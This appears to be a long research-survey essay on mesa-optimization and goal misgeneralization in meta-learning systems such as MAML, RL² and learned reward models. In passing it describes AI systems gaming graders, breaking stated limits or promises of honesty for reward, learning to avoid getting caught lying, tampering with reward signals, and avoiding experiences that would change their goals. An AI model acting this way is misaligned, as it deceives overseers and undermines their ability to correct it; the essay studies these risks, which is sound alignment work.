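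A third commenter accepted that the layer optimizes something but thought this unimportant, because most functions are harmless to optimize and the danger comes from objectives that concern consequences in the world. This seems right about risk. A layer that fits a line to ten points and an agent that plans to gain influence could both meet the definition, so the label alone is little help in judging how dangerous a system is.

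### The count-and-sum network as a hard case

The count-and-sum network outputs $(2+s)/(1+n)$ for $n$ readings with sum $s$. This output always minimizes the sum of its squared distances from 2 and from each reading, a loss that an outer loop could learn for this task, but the network doesn't compare guesses or represent a loss.

Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioral objective, meaning the objective that a system appears to optimize. They note that arguably everything has one. A bottle cap's behavioral objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which isn't useful to know. The network's is much more informative because it predicts the network's answer for any number of readings. So the network has a meaningful behavioral objective but no mesa-objective.

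The network also fails the retargetability test. Its memory holds only the count and sum of the readings, which are the same for 3, 4 and 5 as for 1, 5 and 6. The estimate that minimizes absolute error is the median, which is 4 for the first set and 5 for the second, so no change to the output formula could make the network give the right answer for both.

The strict definition is harder to apply when the comparison is with MesaNet. With only one unknown, a Mesa layer's solver finishes in a single step, which amounts to a division. The two systems then do almost the same arithmetic, so their internal structure barely distinguishes them, although only one has a designer who started from a loss. With many unknowns, their structures do differ, because the solver works through a series of improving guesses.

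Extending the definition to include controllers doesn't settle whether the network is a mesa-optimizer, because the answer still depends on how the network computes its guess. A version that moves its guess part of the way to each new reading computes the gap between the two and reduces it, somewhat as a thermostat does. The version that keeps a count and a sum of the readings gives the same answers without computing that gap.

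### Should the definition require search at all?

Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, is happy to drop the claim that optimization is a good description of trained agents (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). Mikulik considers the main claim to be that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward that trained it, however those goals are best described.

In the same exchanges, Evan Hubinger uses the narrower meaning, reserving the term for something "mechanistically implementing search". A collection of heuristics probably wouldn't count unless it guides a planning process. Hubinger is unsure about humans but would probably include them as atypical cases. His doubt is awkward because the paper introduces mesa-optimization with the example of evolution, a base optimizer that produced human brains.

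Shah argues that if the definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't fit humans, it can't be right. Shah would rather fall back on the broader concern that a trained system may generalize in harmful ways. In exchanges with Mikulik, Shah wants researchers to focus on a middle case, where it makes sense to call the system goal-directed and its goal differs from the training goal, whether or not the system contains an explicit search.

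Another participant, Matthew Barnett, proposes counting a network as a mesa-optimizer if one can interpret it as having goals. He also warns that the narrow definition could lead researchers to look inside a network for a stored objective that doesn't exist.

This goal-directed criterion covers humans and probably RL². It also covers the count-and-sum network if "it is trying to guess the hidden number" is a useful description, and that description does predict every answer the network gives. The criterion therefore avoids the hard questions about search but includes systems that nobody worries about.

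*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training program for alignment researchers, treats the question as a matter of degree. It notes that sparse linear regression might technically satisfy the 2019 definition, and so might an attention layer, since the layer scans many inputs and changes how much each one counts. The post finds such classifications unhelpful and expects real networks to mix heuristics with fragments of search. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on judgment shaped by years of slower calculation.

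Without its built-in tree search, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero still has a rating of 3,055, above the best human players. The network may simulate moves internally or have very good heuristics, and we can't tell which from the rating.

One of the post's arguments against finding a clean search algorithm is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can't repeat a step as often as a problem requires. The argument applies less well to RL²'s recurrent network, which can continue a computation across time steps, and to a language model that writes out its reasoning over many passes. The post also makes the testable prediction that a network trained on small knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, will use heuristics and won't rediscover the standard exact algorithms.

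### Verdicts on each design

The table applies the criteria to each design's inner loop. Retargetability tests whether something is an optimizer at all, so a hand-written search can pass without being a mesa-optimizer.

| Design | Learned search and learned objective | Learned objective, any search | Retargetable search | Learned goal-directed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | No | No | Yes | No, a person wrote the rule and its goal |
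| Learned losses (EPG) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned rules with changing targets (LPG, DiscoRL) | No | Partly, with no single fixed objective | Yes | Yes |
| Learned rewards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned optimizers (Celo2) | No, a person supplies the loss | No | Largely, since they can follow the gradients of new losses | Yes, as controllers |
| MesaNet | No | Partly, within each layer | No, the loss has a fixed form | Unclear for the whole network |
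| One linear attention layer trained on regression | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes, if fitting data counts as a goal |
| Deeper transformers trained on regression | Plausible, but the algorithm is uncertain | Plausible | Not shown | Yes, if fitting data counts as a goal |
| RL² and similar black-box learners | Possible, but behavior can't establish it | Possible | Unknown | Yes |
| Count-and-sum network | No | No | No | Yes, if a useful description is enough |

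## Where can the inner objective diverge from the outer one?

The two objectives can diverge in every kind of meta-learning system, because the outer loop scores only the results of adaptation. The designs differ in where the divergence arises and how easily someone could find it:

- In MAML, the inner loss that a person wrote may have its minimum in a different place from the outer objective.
- MAML's starting weights may carry tendencies that a few gradient steps leave in place, and the adapted network may run an optimizer of its own.
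- A learned loss or reward may depart from what the designer wanted, but it sits in a known part of the system.
- In a black-box learner such as RL², nothing marks where an objective is stored, or whether there is one.

### Selection by behavior

Hubinger and colleagues describe the problem with a pair of equations. They assume that a mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy for its own objective:

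$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is its policy, meaning how it behaves. $O_{\text{base}}$ is the base objective and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the mesa-objective that the weights encode, both written as scores to maximize. The base optimizer chooses weights by how well the policy scores on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior on every training task get the same score.

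The equations have the same form as the two nested problems that define meta-learning, but unlike in MAML, nobody writes the inner objective here.

Suppose an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. They behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general. The inner alignment problem is to make these two objectives agree, while the outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers intend.

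*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies a failure of outer alignment. In some of its tasks, an agent gets more reward by breaking limits stated in its context, such as by making more service calls than it is allowed. Violations could become frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data. An inner objective that matched this reward perfectly would still produce violations.

Training can fail to distinguish two objectives even when the data contain enough information to do so. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights up. The timing shows that the reward is for the light, but an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light, so both get the same score.

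*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in trained agents. In one grid world, the agent earned a point for each apple and lost one when a monster hit it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no points. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

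Small changes to the training tasks can sometimes prevent the inner objective from diverging from the outer one. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the far right of the level, and an agent trained this way runs to the end and mostly ignores coins placed elsewhere. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training led the agent to collect it wherever it was. But the designer has to know which feature to vary, and many features stay constant throughout training without anyone noticing.

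Training tasks that separate the intended goal from a wrong one may not help much if they are rare, because the outer loop averages over tasks. If one training maze in a thousand has a blue door instead of a red one, an agent that seeks red things loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, and training may end before it removes this small loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a wrong goal can survive training that only approximately maximizes average reward, but not training that minimizes worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In grid-world experiments, methods that selected training tasks by regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policies the theory requires.

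A substitute objective can also save computation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who cares only about passing on its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly takes much less computation. An inner loop with little time per task could likewise benefit from a simple substitute for the outer objective.

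### A stated loss with the wrong minimum

In the hidden-number task, the readings are 3, 4 and 5, and MAML's guess starts at 2 and moves with a step size of 0.75. Given these readings, the hidden number has mean 3.5 and variance 0.25, so a guess $g$ has an expected squared error of $0.25 + (g - 3.5)^2$. The inner loss is half the mean squared distance to the readings. Taking more steps has opposite effects on the two:

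| Inner steps | Guess | Inner loss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3.875 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Very many | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Every step lowers the inner loss, but after the first step the error, which the outer objective measures, rises. Averaged over all tasks, instead of only those with these readings, the error rises from 0.25 to 1/3.

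The outer loop compensates for the difference by learning a step size that stops the guess in the right place. If the system is trained with two inner steps, the outer loop learns a step size of 0.5, which moves the guess from 2 to 3 and then to 3.5. The system therefore performs perfectly with two steps, but the mismatch appears when a user takes more.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar situation in mesa-optimizers, which they call suboptimality alignment. A cleaning robot might aim to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believe that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. It would clean well until it learned that the dirt still exists. In both cases, a limit on the optimization hides a wrong objective, and more optimization or better information can make the results worse. The MAML case is much easier to diagnose because anyone can read the loss and see that it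 leaves out the background average of 2.

### What a few steps leave in place

The inner loop changes the weights only in ways that affect the support loss. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every support example. The gradient for $w_2$ is then always 0, so the inner loop leaves $w_2$ at its starting value. If $x_2$ is 5 in a later example, the prediction depends heavily on a weight that only the outer loop has trained.

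Deep networks rarely separate this neatly, but the evidence for feature reuse suggests that a few steps can still leave most of the network nearly unchanged. For instance, the MAML agents that went towards their old goals in sparse-reward navigation never earned the reward that could have corrected them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how early goals persist through later training. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on another object for 3 million time steps. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

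The agents' preferences were consistent enough that Brown and Young could use one score per object to predict the more common choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even those the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, such as color, agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing.

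Brown and Young's training stages were ordinary reinforcement learning, so they are only an analogy for MAML. MAML's outer loop trains the starting weights to change quickly, which might help remove old goals. But a few inner steps are far less training than Brown and Young's second stage, which didn't remove the old preferences.

Even with a hand-written inner loss, the adapted network might also contain a mesa-optimizer, though this is speculative. If the starting weights encoded a search and an objective for it, the inner gradient steps could change that objective only through its effects on the support loss. Hubinger and colleagues' equations would then apply within a single task, which may have only a few examples to distinguish one objective from another.

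### A learned reward can be wrong in a known place

Shah and colleagues give a simple example of a learned reward with a hand-written search. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, after seeing two of her past choices. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and then picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights for these features are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. The table shows her first choice, along with a made-up later one:

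| Available flights | Alice's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights select the non-stop flight in the past choice and give the same result for the other flight Alice booked. In the new choice, the assistant books the expensive night flight, the one Alice would like less, because its reward is wrong even though its search works perfectly.

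Improving the rest of the system can make this failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a learned reward model. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better model of the environment helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. A flight assistant that could search more airlines would find even more expensive night flights.

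Someone who reads the three numbers can see that the assistant gives a positive weight to cost, and can change that weight. EPG's learned loss is just as easy to locate but much harder to read. A reward that differs from the designer's objective can also help an agent that plans only a short way ahead, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. To find out whether it is, one has to check whether the agent's score on the designer's measure falls in new situations.

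### Does a black-box learner pursue its reward input?

An RL² agent receives its latest reward as an input at every step. It might use that reward to find whatever behavior earns the most in the current task, or it might pursue something that always accompanied reward in training. Its performance in training can't show which of these it learned to do.

Performance on bandits fell to chance when Wang and colleagues removed the signal, so the network does use it. But a network can use an input as evidence without having it as an objective. For example, the count-and-sum network depends entirely on its readings, but nothing in it favors high readings over low ones.

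Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit suggests a way to test whether a network pursues reward or follows a fixed rule. In training, the eleventh arm always identified the arm that paid 5. A researcher could make it identify an arm that pays 1, so that the reward input contradicts the clue. A network that pursued reward would then try other arms, while one that followed a fixed rule would keep pulling the identified arm.

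A DeepMind agent faced a similar conflict. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained it to learn from an expert in a simulated 3D world. The agent has to visit colored spheres in a hidden order that changes from episode to episode, gaining a point for each correct sphere and losing one for each incorrect one. With five spheres, only 2 of the 24 possible circular orders are correct, so guessing rarely works. During training, a scripted bot visited the spheres in a correct order, disappearing and reappearing at random times.

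The agent observes its previous reward and a laser scan of its surroundings. It has an LSTM memory, and its weights stay fixed at test time. Bhoopchand and colleagues took this setup from RL² and the similar method of Wang and colleagues. Unlike in RL², each task is one long episode, and an extra training loss made the network predict the bot's position. The trained agent follows the bot and can repeat its route after the bot leaves.

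In an experiment described by Shah and colleagues, an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in an incorrect order replaced the bot. The researchers had never rewarded the agent for following anyone, but it followed the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy, even though every mistake showed up in its reward input.

### A wrong goal or a failure to adapt?

Shah and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. The agent got stuck near the top of the map when its view was upside down, so it had lost the ability to do the task. With the anti-expert, it still avoided obstacles and reached spheres skillfully, which they count as goal misgeneralization. Their definition also requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would be enough, but it doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

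The agent may not meet the capability requirement. According to Bhoopchand and colleagues, it could not solve the task without a bot. To do well with an anti-expert, it would have had to find the correct order by itself, which it may never have learned to do. On this reading, its inner loop failed to adapt, and it could only follow the bot. Still, an agent that pursued reward could have stopped entering spheres, which would have kept its score from falling further.

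Another of Bhoopchand and colleagues' tests is harder to explain as a lack of ability. The bot took the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one. The agent followed the bot onto the incorrect route, even though it had already experienced the correct one and could normally repeat a route from memory once the bot was gone. This is better evidence of a wrong goal, but it comes from a plot of a single episode. A fixed rule such as "follow the bot if it is visible, otherwise repeat the last route" would also produce this behavior without any stored objective.

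Bhoopchand and colleagues also found units in the network that tracked whether the bot was present, and one that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward. These units are consistent with an agent that responds more to the bot and the spheres than to reward, but they don't show that the network optimizes for either.

The researchers attribute the failure to training with near-perfect bots, so that following the bot was equivalent to finding the correct order. In an earlier run in a small, flat world, the agent eventually learned to try different orders until it found a correct one, and no longer needed the bot. For the main agent, the researchers automatically raised the difficulty as it improved, so that the bot's help stayed valuable.

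The agent from that earlier run would be a better subject for the anti-expert test, because it can find the order alone and has to use its reward input to do so. If it still followed the anti-expert, the reason probably wouldn't be a lack of ability. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind on an RL²-style agent, though one may exist.

RL² agents did worse than untrained agents on unfamiliar navigation tasks, and their scores are ambiguous in the same way. The agents may have kept going to their old goals or been unable to use the new rewards, and we can't tell which from an average score.

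The support data can also leave a task ambiguous. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each example had exactly two unknown variables, whose values the model was supposed to request from the user. It handled one or three unknowns correctly, but for $6 + 2$ it output "What's 6?", even though the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. The model could do the arithmetic, so Shah and colleagues interpret its goal as asking at least one question before answering. It may instead have copied the format of the examples.

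### Evidence from related experiments

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which a network trained on a set of bandit problems and then, with its weights frozen, faced bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training. Its performance still improved as its context grew, so it can't simply have repeated the choices rewarded in training. Black-box learners can therefore, at least sometimes, follow new rewards that contradict a pattern from training. But a bandit problem has no bot to follow, so the result doesn't show what such a network would do when a strong cue conflicts with reward.

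Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied a similar conflict in small language models that play text puzzles. The evidence in context was a failed action rather than a reward input. In one puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the probability that it has changed after $k$ failures with the key is

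$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^{k}},$$

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

Before reinforcement learning, the models' probability of switching was close to these figures. Reinforcement learning lowered it from 22% to 10% after one failure and raised it from 56% to 77% after two, moving both towards the best choice. But when at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the original training games showed a player switching in time, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and reinforcement learning made switching even rarer.

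Failed adaptation explains the model's repeated attempts to use a broken key better than a goal of using keys does, because reinforcement learning can't reward a switch that the model almost never tries. With four to eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch at the one-in-232 level.

An agent that does pursue reward can diverge from its designers' intentions in a different way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on documents that made opposite claims about what the automated grader rewards, then gave both copies a coding task in which finishing the work meant breaking a promise to be honest.

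A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The model's behavior thus came to depend much more on what the documents said the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues trained these beliefs into the weights because a capable model might disbelieve a false claim in its prompt, or recognize it as a test. RL² instead receives actual rewards as inputs, so the experiment is only an indirect guide to it. But the experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can produce a system that tracks the grader's reward even when this conflicts with what its developers want.

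## Does hand-designing the update rule make the objective easier to control?

Hand-designing the update rule can make the objective easier to control, mainly when it keeps the objective in a separate part of the system that a designer can train, check and restrict. The objective may still be wrong in situations that training didn't cover, and even a learner written entirely by hand can pick up goals that nobody wrote. Readable learning rules also have a drawback. In a 2025 comparison of ways to produce them, they did well with a few familiar inputs but mostly failed to make use of a larger number.

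### The case for a built-in search

Hubinger and colleagues give two arguments for building an optimizer into a system. One is that it reduces the benefit of learning another. A plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to develop something like a tree search. The best programs for chess, Go and shogi combine trained heuristics with a hand-written tree search, so training has less to gain by producing one.

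This argument depends on diminishing returns. In the paper's formula for the optimization each task receives, $(P - f(x))/N + x$, a built-in search adds the same number of bits whatever the amount $x$ of learned search, so it doesn't change which $x$ gives the highest total. It matters only if a task needs a limited amount of optimization. Suppose good play takes 10 bits and the built-in search supplies 8. A learned search can then add at most 2 useful bits, which may not justify the training it uses up. In a game where more search always improves play, a built-in search might not reduce the pressure to learn another at all.

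The other argument is that a designer can train the objective directly, by training a model to predict the reward and having a powerful hand-written optimizer choose actions based on its predictions. The reward model is penalized for every wrong prediction, including those that would have led to good behavior. Training that scores only behavior doesn't correct a wrong objective as long as it leads to the right actions.

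In the lamp example, the light and the reward both come ten seconds after each button press. Training on behavior can't distinguish an agent that values the press from one that values the light. But a reward model that credits the press predicts a reward of 1 at the press and 0 ten seconds later. Both predictions are wrong, so training will correct the model.

### What a designer can do with a separate objective

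As Mikulik argued, a programmer can fit a separate objective to a chosen target or restrict its form, which is much harder when the objective is spread through a recurrent network. Shah and colleagues' flight assistant is a simple example of how useful this access is. Its user, Alice, has true weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, but the assistant learned weights of 1, −5 and 2 from two of her bookings.

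A programmer could correct those weights by asking Alice to rate all three flights in the past choice. She would rate them −10, −12 and −13, and only her own three weights produce those ratings. The programmer could also require the weight on cost to be zero or negative, since few people prefer to pay more. That rule excludes the learned weight of 1 without new data.

A separate objective also makes some errors visible early. Hubinger and colleagues describe a method from Ibarz and co-authors that plots a learned reward against the true one for the same behavior. If the two don't rise together, something is wrong. The assistant gives its highest score to the flight Alice chose, but it reverses the order of the two she rejected, scoring them 1 and 3 where she scores them −12 and −13. A plot of all three flights would reveal the mistake before the assistant booked a flight she disliked. This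 check isn't possible for an RL² agent, because it has no such score to plot.

Restricting the form of a learned objective also works when the objective contains a neural network. Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), one of the algorithms that Goldie and colleagues study, replaces the part of PPO that penalizes large changes to the policy. A mathematical framework called mirror learning gives guarantees for such algorithms if the penalty is never negative and if both its value and its slope are zero when the policy hasn't changed. LPO's designers built these conditions into the network. Its inputs are all zero when the policy hasn't changed, it has no constant terms, and a final step replaces negative outputs with zero. The designers could therefore rely on these conditions without understanding everything else the network had learned.

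### What the training data leave open

Hubinger and colleagues concede that a learned model of the objective is still underdetermined outside the training distribution. In the lamp example, a reward model could predict a reward ten seconds after every press, whether or not the lamp lights up. It would make no mistakes in training and would fail only when the bulb burned out. Direct training removes prediction errors on the training data, but it can't distinguish between two models that predict those data equally well.

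The flight assistant has the same limitation. If every flight Alice rated left during the day, her ratings would contain no information about the weight for night flights. If she also cared about legroom, no choice of the three weights would represent her preferences. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer approximately aligned when its objective differs from the intended one only because it can't represent that objective exactly. A larger model would reduce this error, but they expect larger models to be more likely to develop their own optimizers.

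### A second optimizer

Mikulik's argument depends on the parts of the system learning as intended and on no other optimizer developing alongside the built-in one, and nothing guarantees either condition. A built-in optimizer may also be too limited to replace a learned one. For example, each of MesaNet's regression solvers serves only one layer.

In a chess program, the network that rates positions could develop a second search, because a position's value depends on the moves that follow and looking ahead might improve the ratings. The designer can make this less likely by limiting the network's memory and computing time. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favor learned optimizers and time limits to discourage them, but they warn that time limits can also favor a substitute for the intended objective that is quicker to compute.

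Reward models that predict human approval may be a riskier case. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people could require reproducing something like human judgment, including the motives behind it, and that a system able to reason about optimizers could use the same mechanisms to optimize. If so, training the objective on human judgments could introduce an optimizer into the component meant to contain only an objective. This is speculative, and their paper includes no experiment that tests it.

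### Steered optimizers

A more basic problem is that a person can write every line of a learning algorithm without determining what it will learn to want. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, describes a system with two layers. The inner layer, which people write, learns a model of the world, makes plans and acts. The base layer watches it and sends signals, such as rewards, while it runs. The inner layer works out what predicts those rewards, adopts that as a goal and plans to achieve it. Byrnes compares this design with the one in which training discovers the inner algorithm:

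| | Discovered inner algorithm | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the inner algorithm | Training finds it | People write it |
| What the base layer does | Runs the algorithm, scores it and changes it | Watches the algorithm run and sends it signals |
| Can people understand it? | Not without special tools | At first, but less and less as it learns |
| Its goals | Unknown, and it may have none | Formed from the signals, but unknown at any given time |
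| Training episodes | Probably millions | As few as one very long one |

RL² belongs in the first column. MAML fits neither exactly, because people write its update rule but training finds the weights it starts from.

Byrnes thinks it may be impossible to write the goal into the code as well if the system builds its model of the world from scratch. If the goal is to make paperclips, the code can't refer to paperclips, because the system has no such concept until it has learned for a while. The flight assistant avoids this problem only because a person supplied cost, stops and night flights as its inputs.

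A very simple learner can also acquire an unintended goal. Suppose an agent plays the video game CoinRun, and the coin lies by the wall at the far right of every training level. A hand-written rule initially gives the coin and the wall a value of 0 each. After each level, the rule subtracts the total value of everything the agent reached from the reward, then adds a quarter of the difference to the value of each thing reached. The agent reaches both the coin and the wall and receives a reward of 1, so both values rise to 0.25 after one level and 0.375 after two, and approach 0.5. The agent ends up valuing the wall as much as the coin, even though the update rule is completely transparent.

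Further steering can correct this. If the coin moves and the agent goes to the wall, it gets no reward, and the wall's value falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so the agent prefers the coin on the next level. But the correction happens only if the agent has the experience that produces it. Byrnes gives the example of someone who won't try a drug because they fear becoming addicted, which would give them a goal they don't want now. A capable planner that understood how its designers steered it might likewise avoid experiences that would change its goals.

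Byrnes restates the problem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026. In the kind of system it describes, people write the reward function, and the system learns a value function that estimates how good each plan is. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, a system that has been penalized only for lies its overseers noticed could learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. The system can also attribute a reward or penalty to the wrong cause, just as someone who is punched by Tessa but thinks it was her identical twin Jessa will become wary of Jessa.

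Better predictions don't always help. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would assign a very high value to plans to tamper with the reward signal, because tampering would produce reward. Hubinger and colleagues' proposal has the same problem if the model learns to predict the reward signal and the planner is capable enough to interfere with it. A system also needs to accept correction willingly by the time it may be able to interfere with changes to its goals, which it is too incompetent to do early in training.

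Much of this concerns future systems that plan in the real world, and it draws on Byrnes's view that the human brain works roughly as a steered optimizer. In 2020, Byrnes couldn't think of an existing AI system of this kind offhand. The argument about unintended goals doesn't require such a system, as the CoinRun learner shows. People who write the update rule by hand know how it changes the system's goals, but to predict those goals they also need to know what experience the system will have.

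### What readable learning rules cost

Hand-written and learned rules have different practical costs too. Goldie and colleagues compared five ways of producing part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm:

- **Black-box learning** trains a neural network to do the job.
- **Same-size distillation** trains a second network to copy the first one's outputs on artificial inputs.
- **Smaller distillation** does the same with a network whose layers are half as wide.
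- **Symbolic distillation** searches for a mathematical formula that imitates the trained network.
- **Language-model proposal** asks OpenAI's o3-mini to write new algorithms as code. It starts from a known algorithm and receives a score after each attempt.

The researchers used these methods to produce LPO's penalty, several learned optimizers and LPG, whose recurrent network sets targets for an agent's policy and predictions. For the penalty and most of the optimizers, training used either a simulated four-legged robot or four simple video games. The tests covered ten environments, with 16 random seeds in each. LPG trained on grid worlds and faced the video games as a test. Goldie and colleagues summarize the costs as follows:

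| Method | Interpretability | Handles complex rules | New experience needed | Speed of training | Speed of the finished rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Poor | Best of the five | A lot | Slow | Slow |
| Same-size distillation | Poor | Well | None | Slow | Slow |
| Smaller distillation | Poor | Well | None | Medium | Medium |
| Symbolic distillation | Fair | Badly | None | Medium to slow | Fast |
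| Language-model proposal | Good | Fairly well | Little | Fast | Fast |

("None" doesn't count the experience used to train the original network.) A search for formulas from scratch would need far more attempts than a language model, which usually needs only tens. The search that found the optimizer Lion tested 30,000 candidates in a single run. In one language-model search for a new penalty, the existing PPO penalty scored 0.970. The model's first proposal caused an error, its corrected version scored 0.975, and the next two proposals scored 0.941 and 0.630.

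The two readable methods had very different results depending on what they had to learn:

| Learned part | Symbolic distillation | Language-model proposal |
|---|---|---|
| LPO's penalty | Similar to the network | Worst on the training tasks, best on new ones |
| Optimizer with 8 inputs | Struggled | Best on training tasks and new ones |
| OPEN, an optimizer with 20 inputs | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
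| LPG | Not tried | Not tried |

OPEN's extra inputs include how far training has progressed and how active each neuron is. The language model couldn't use these inputs well, even with explanations of what they meant. Its successful version of OPEN with memory stayed close to Adam, the standard optimizer it started from, and used the extra inputs only to treat layers differently. Later attempts to use more of them made performance much worse.

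The language model's optimizers also had an advantage because the researchers had tuned a learning rate for each environment. The comparison used only one training run per learned algorithm, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the results are a reason to try a language model when a good starting algorithm exists and the inputs are easy to understand. For rules with many inputs, black-box learning was practically the only method that worked.

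Copying a network into another of the same size sometimes improved results on new tasks with little downside, but it didn't make the learned rule any easier to understand.

### Which of the results concern the objective?

Most of the study's results measure performance. In the optimizer experiments, a person wrote the loss, and every method produced a rule for lowering it. The rankings therefore show which rules trained agents well but not which method gives a designer more control over what the agents pursue. As with RL², a low score on unfamiliar tasks could result from a wrong goal or just poor learning.

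The interpretability ratings are more relevant, though they are the researchers' subjective judgments. Readers can also learn from the published formulas themselves. For example, the language model's penalty from the video-game experiment multiplies a measure of how much the policy has changed by the action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected, and replaces negative results with zero. So when an action turns out worse than expected, the penalty is zero however much the policy changes. By contrast, with PPO's usual settings, halving the probability of an action with an advantage of −1 incurs a penalty of 0.3. A reader can see this difference in one line of code, whereas finding it in a neural network would take many tests.

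One of the failed formulas for OPEN is even easier to diagnose. It changes every weight by −0.00041 plus random noise and never uses the direction of the gradient, so anyone who reads it can see that it isn't lowering the loss.

Both formulas describe how a policy network changes, not what the finished agent will value, and the network itself remains hard to interpret. Byrnes's argument about steered optimizers therefore applies to these agents even when people can understand every step of the update.

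LPG would have been the most informative case for testing control of the objective, because its learned targets replace much of what an agent normally learns from. But the study includes no readable version of it. LPG has 19 inputs, so a formula covering 20 time steps would need 380 variables, and the researchers judged symbolic distillation impractical. They also left out language-model proposals, because LPG's predictions have such an unusual form that the literature had no suitable algorithm to start from.
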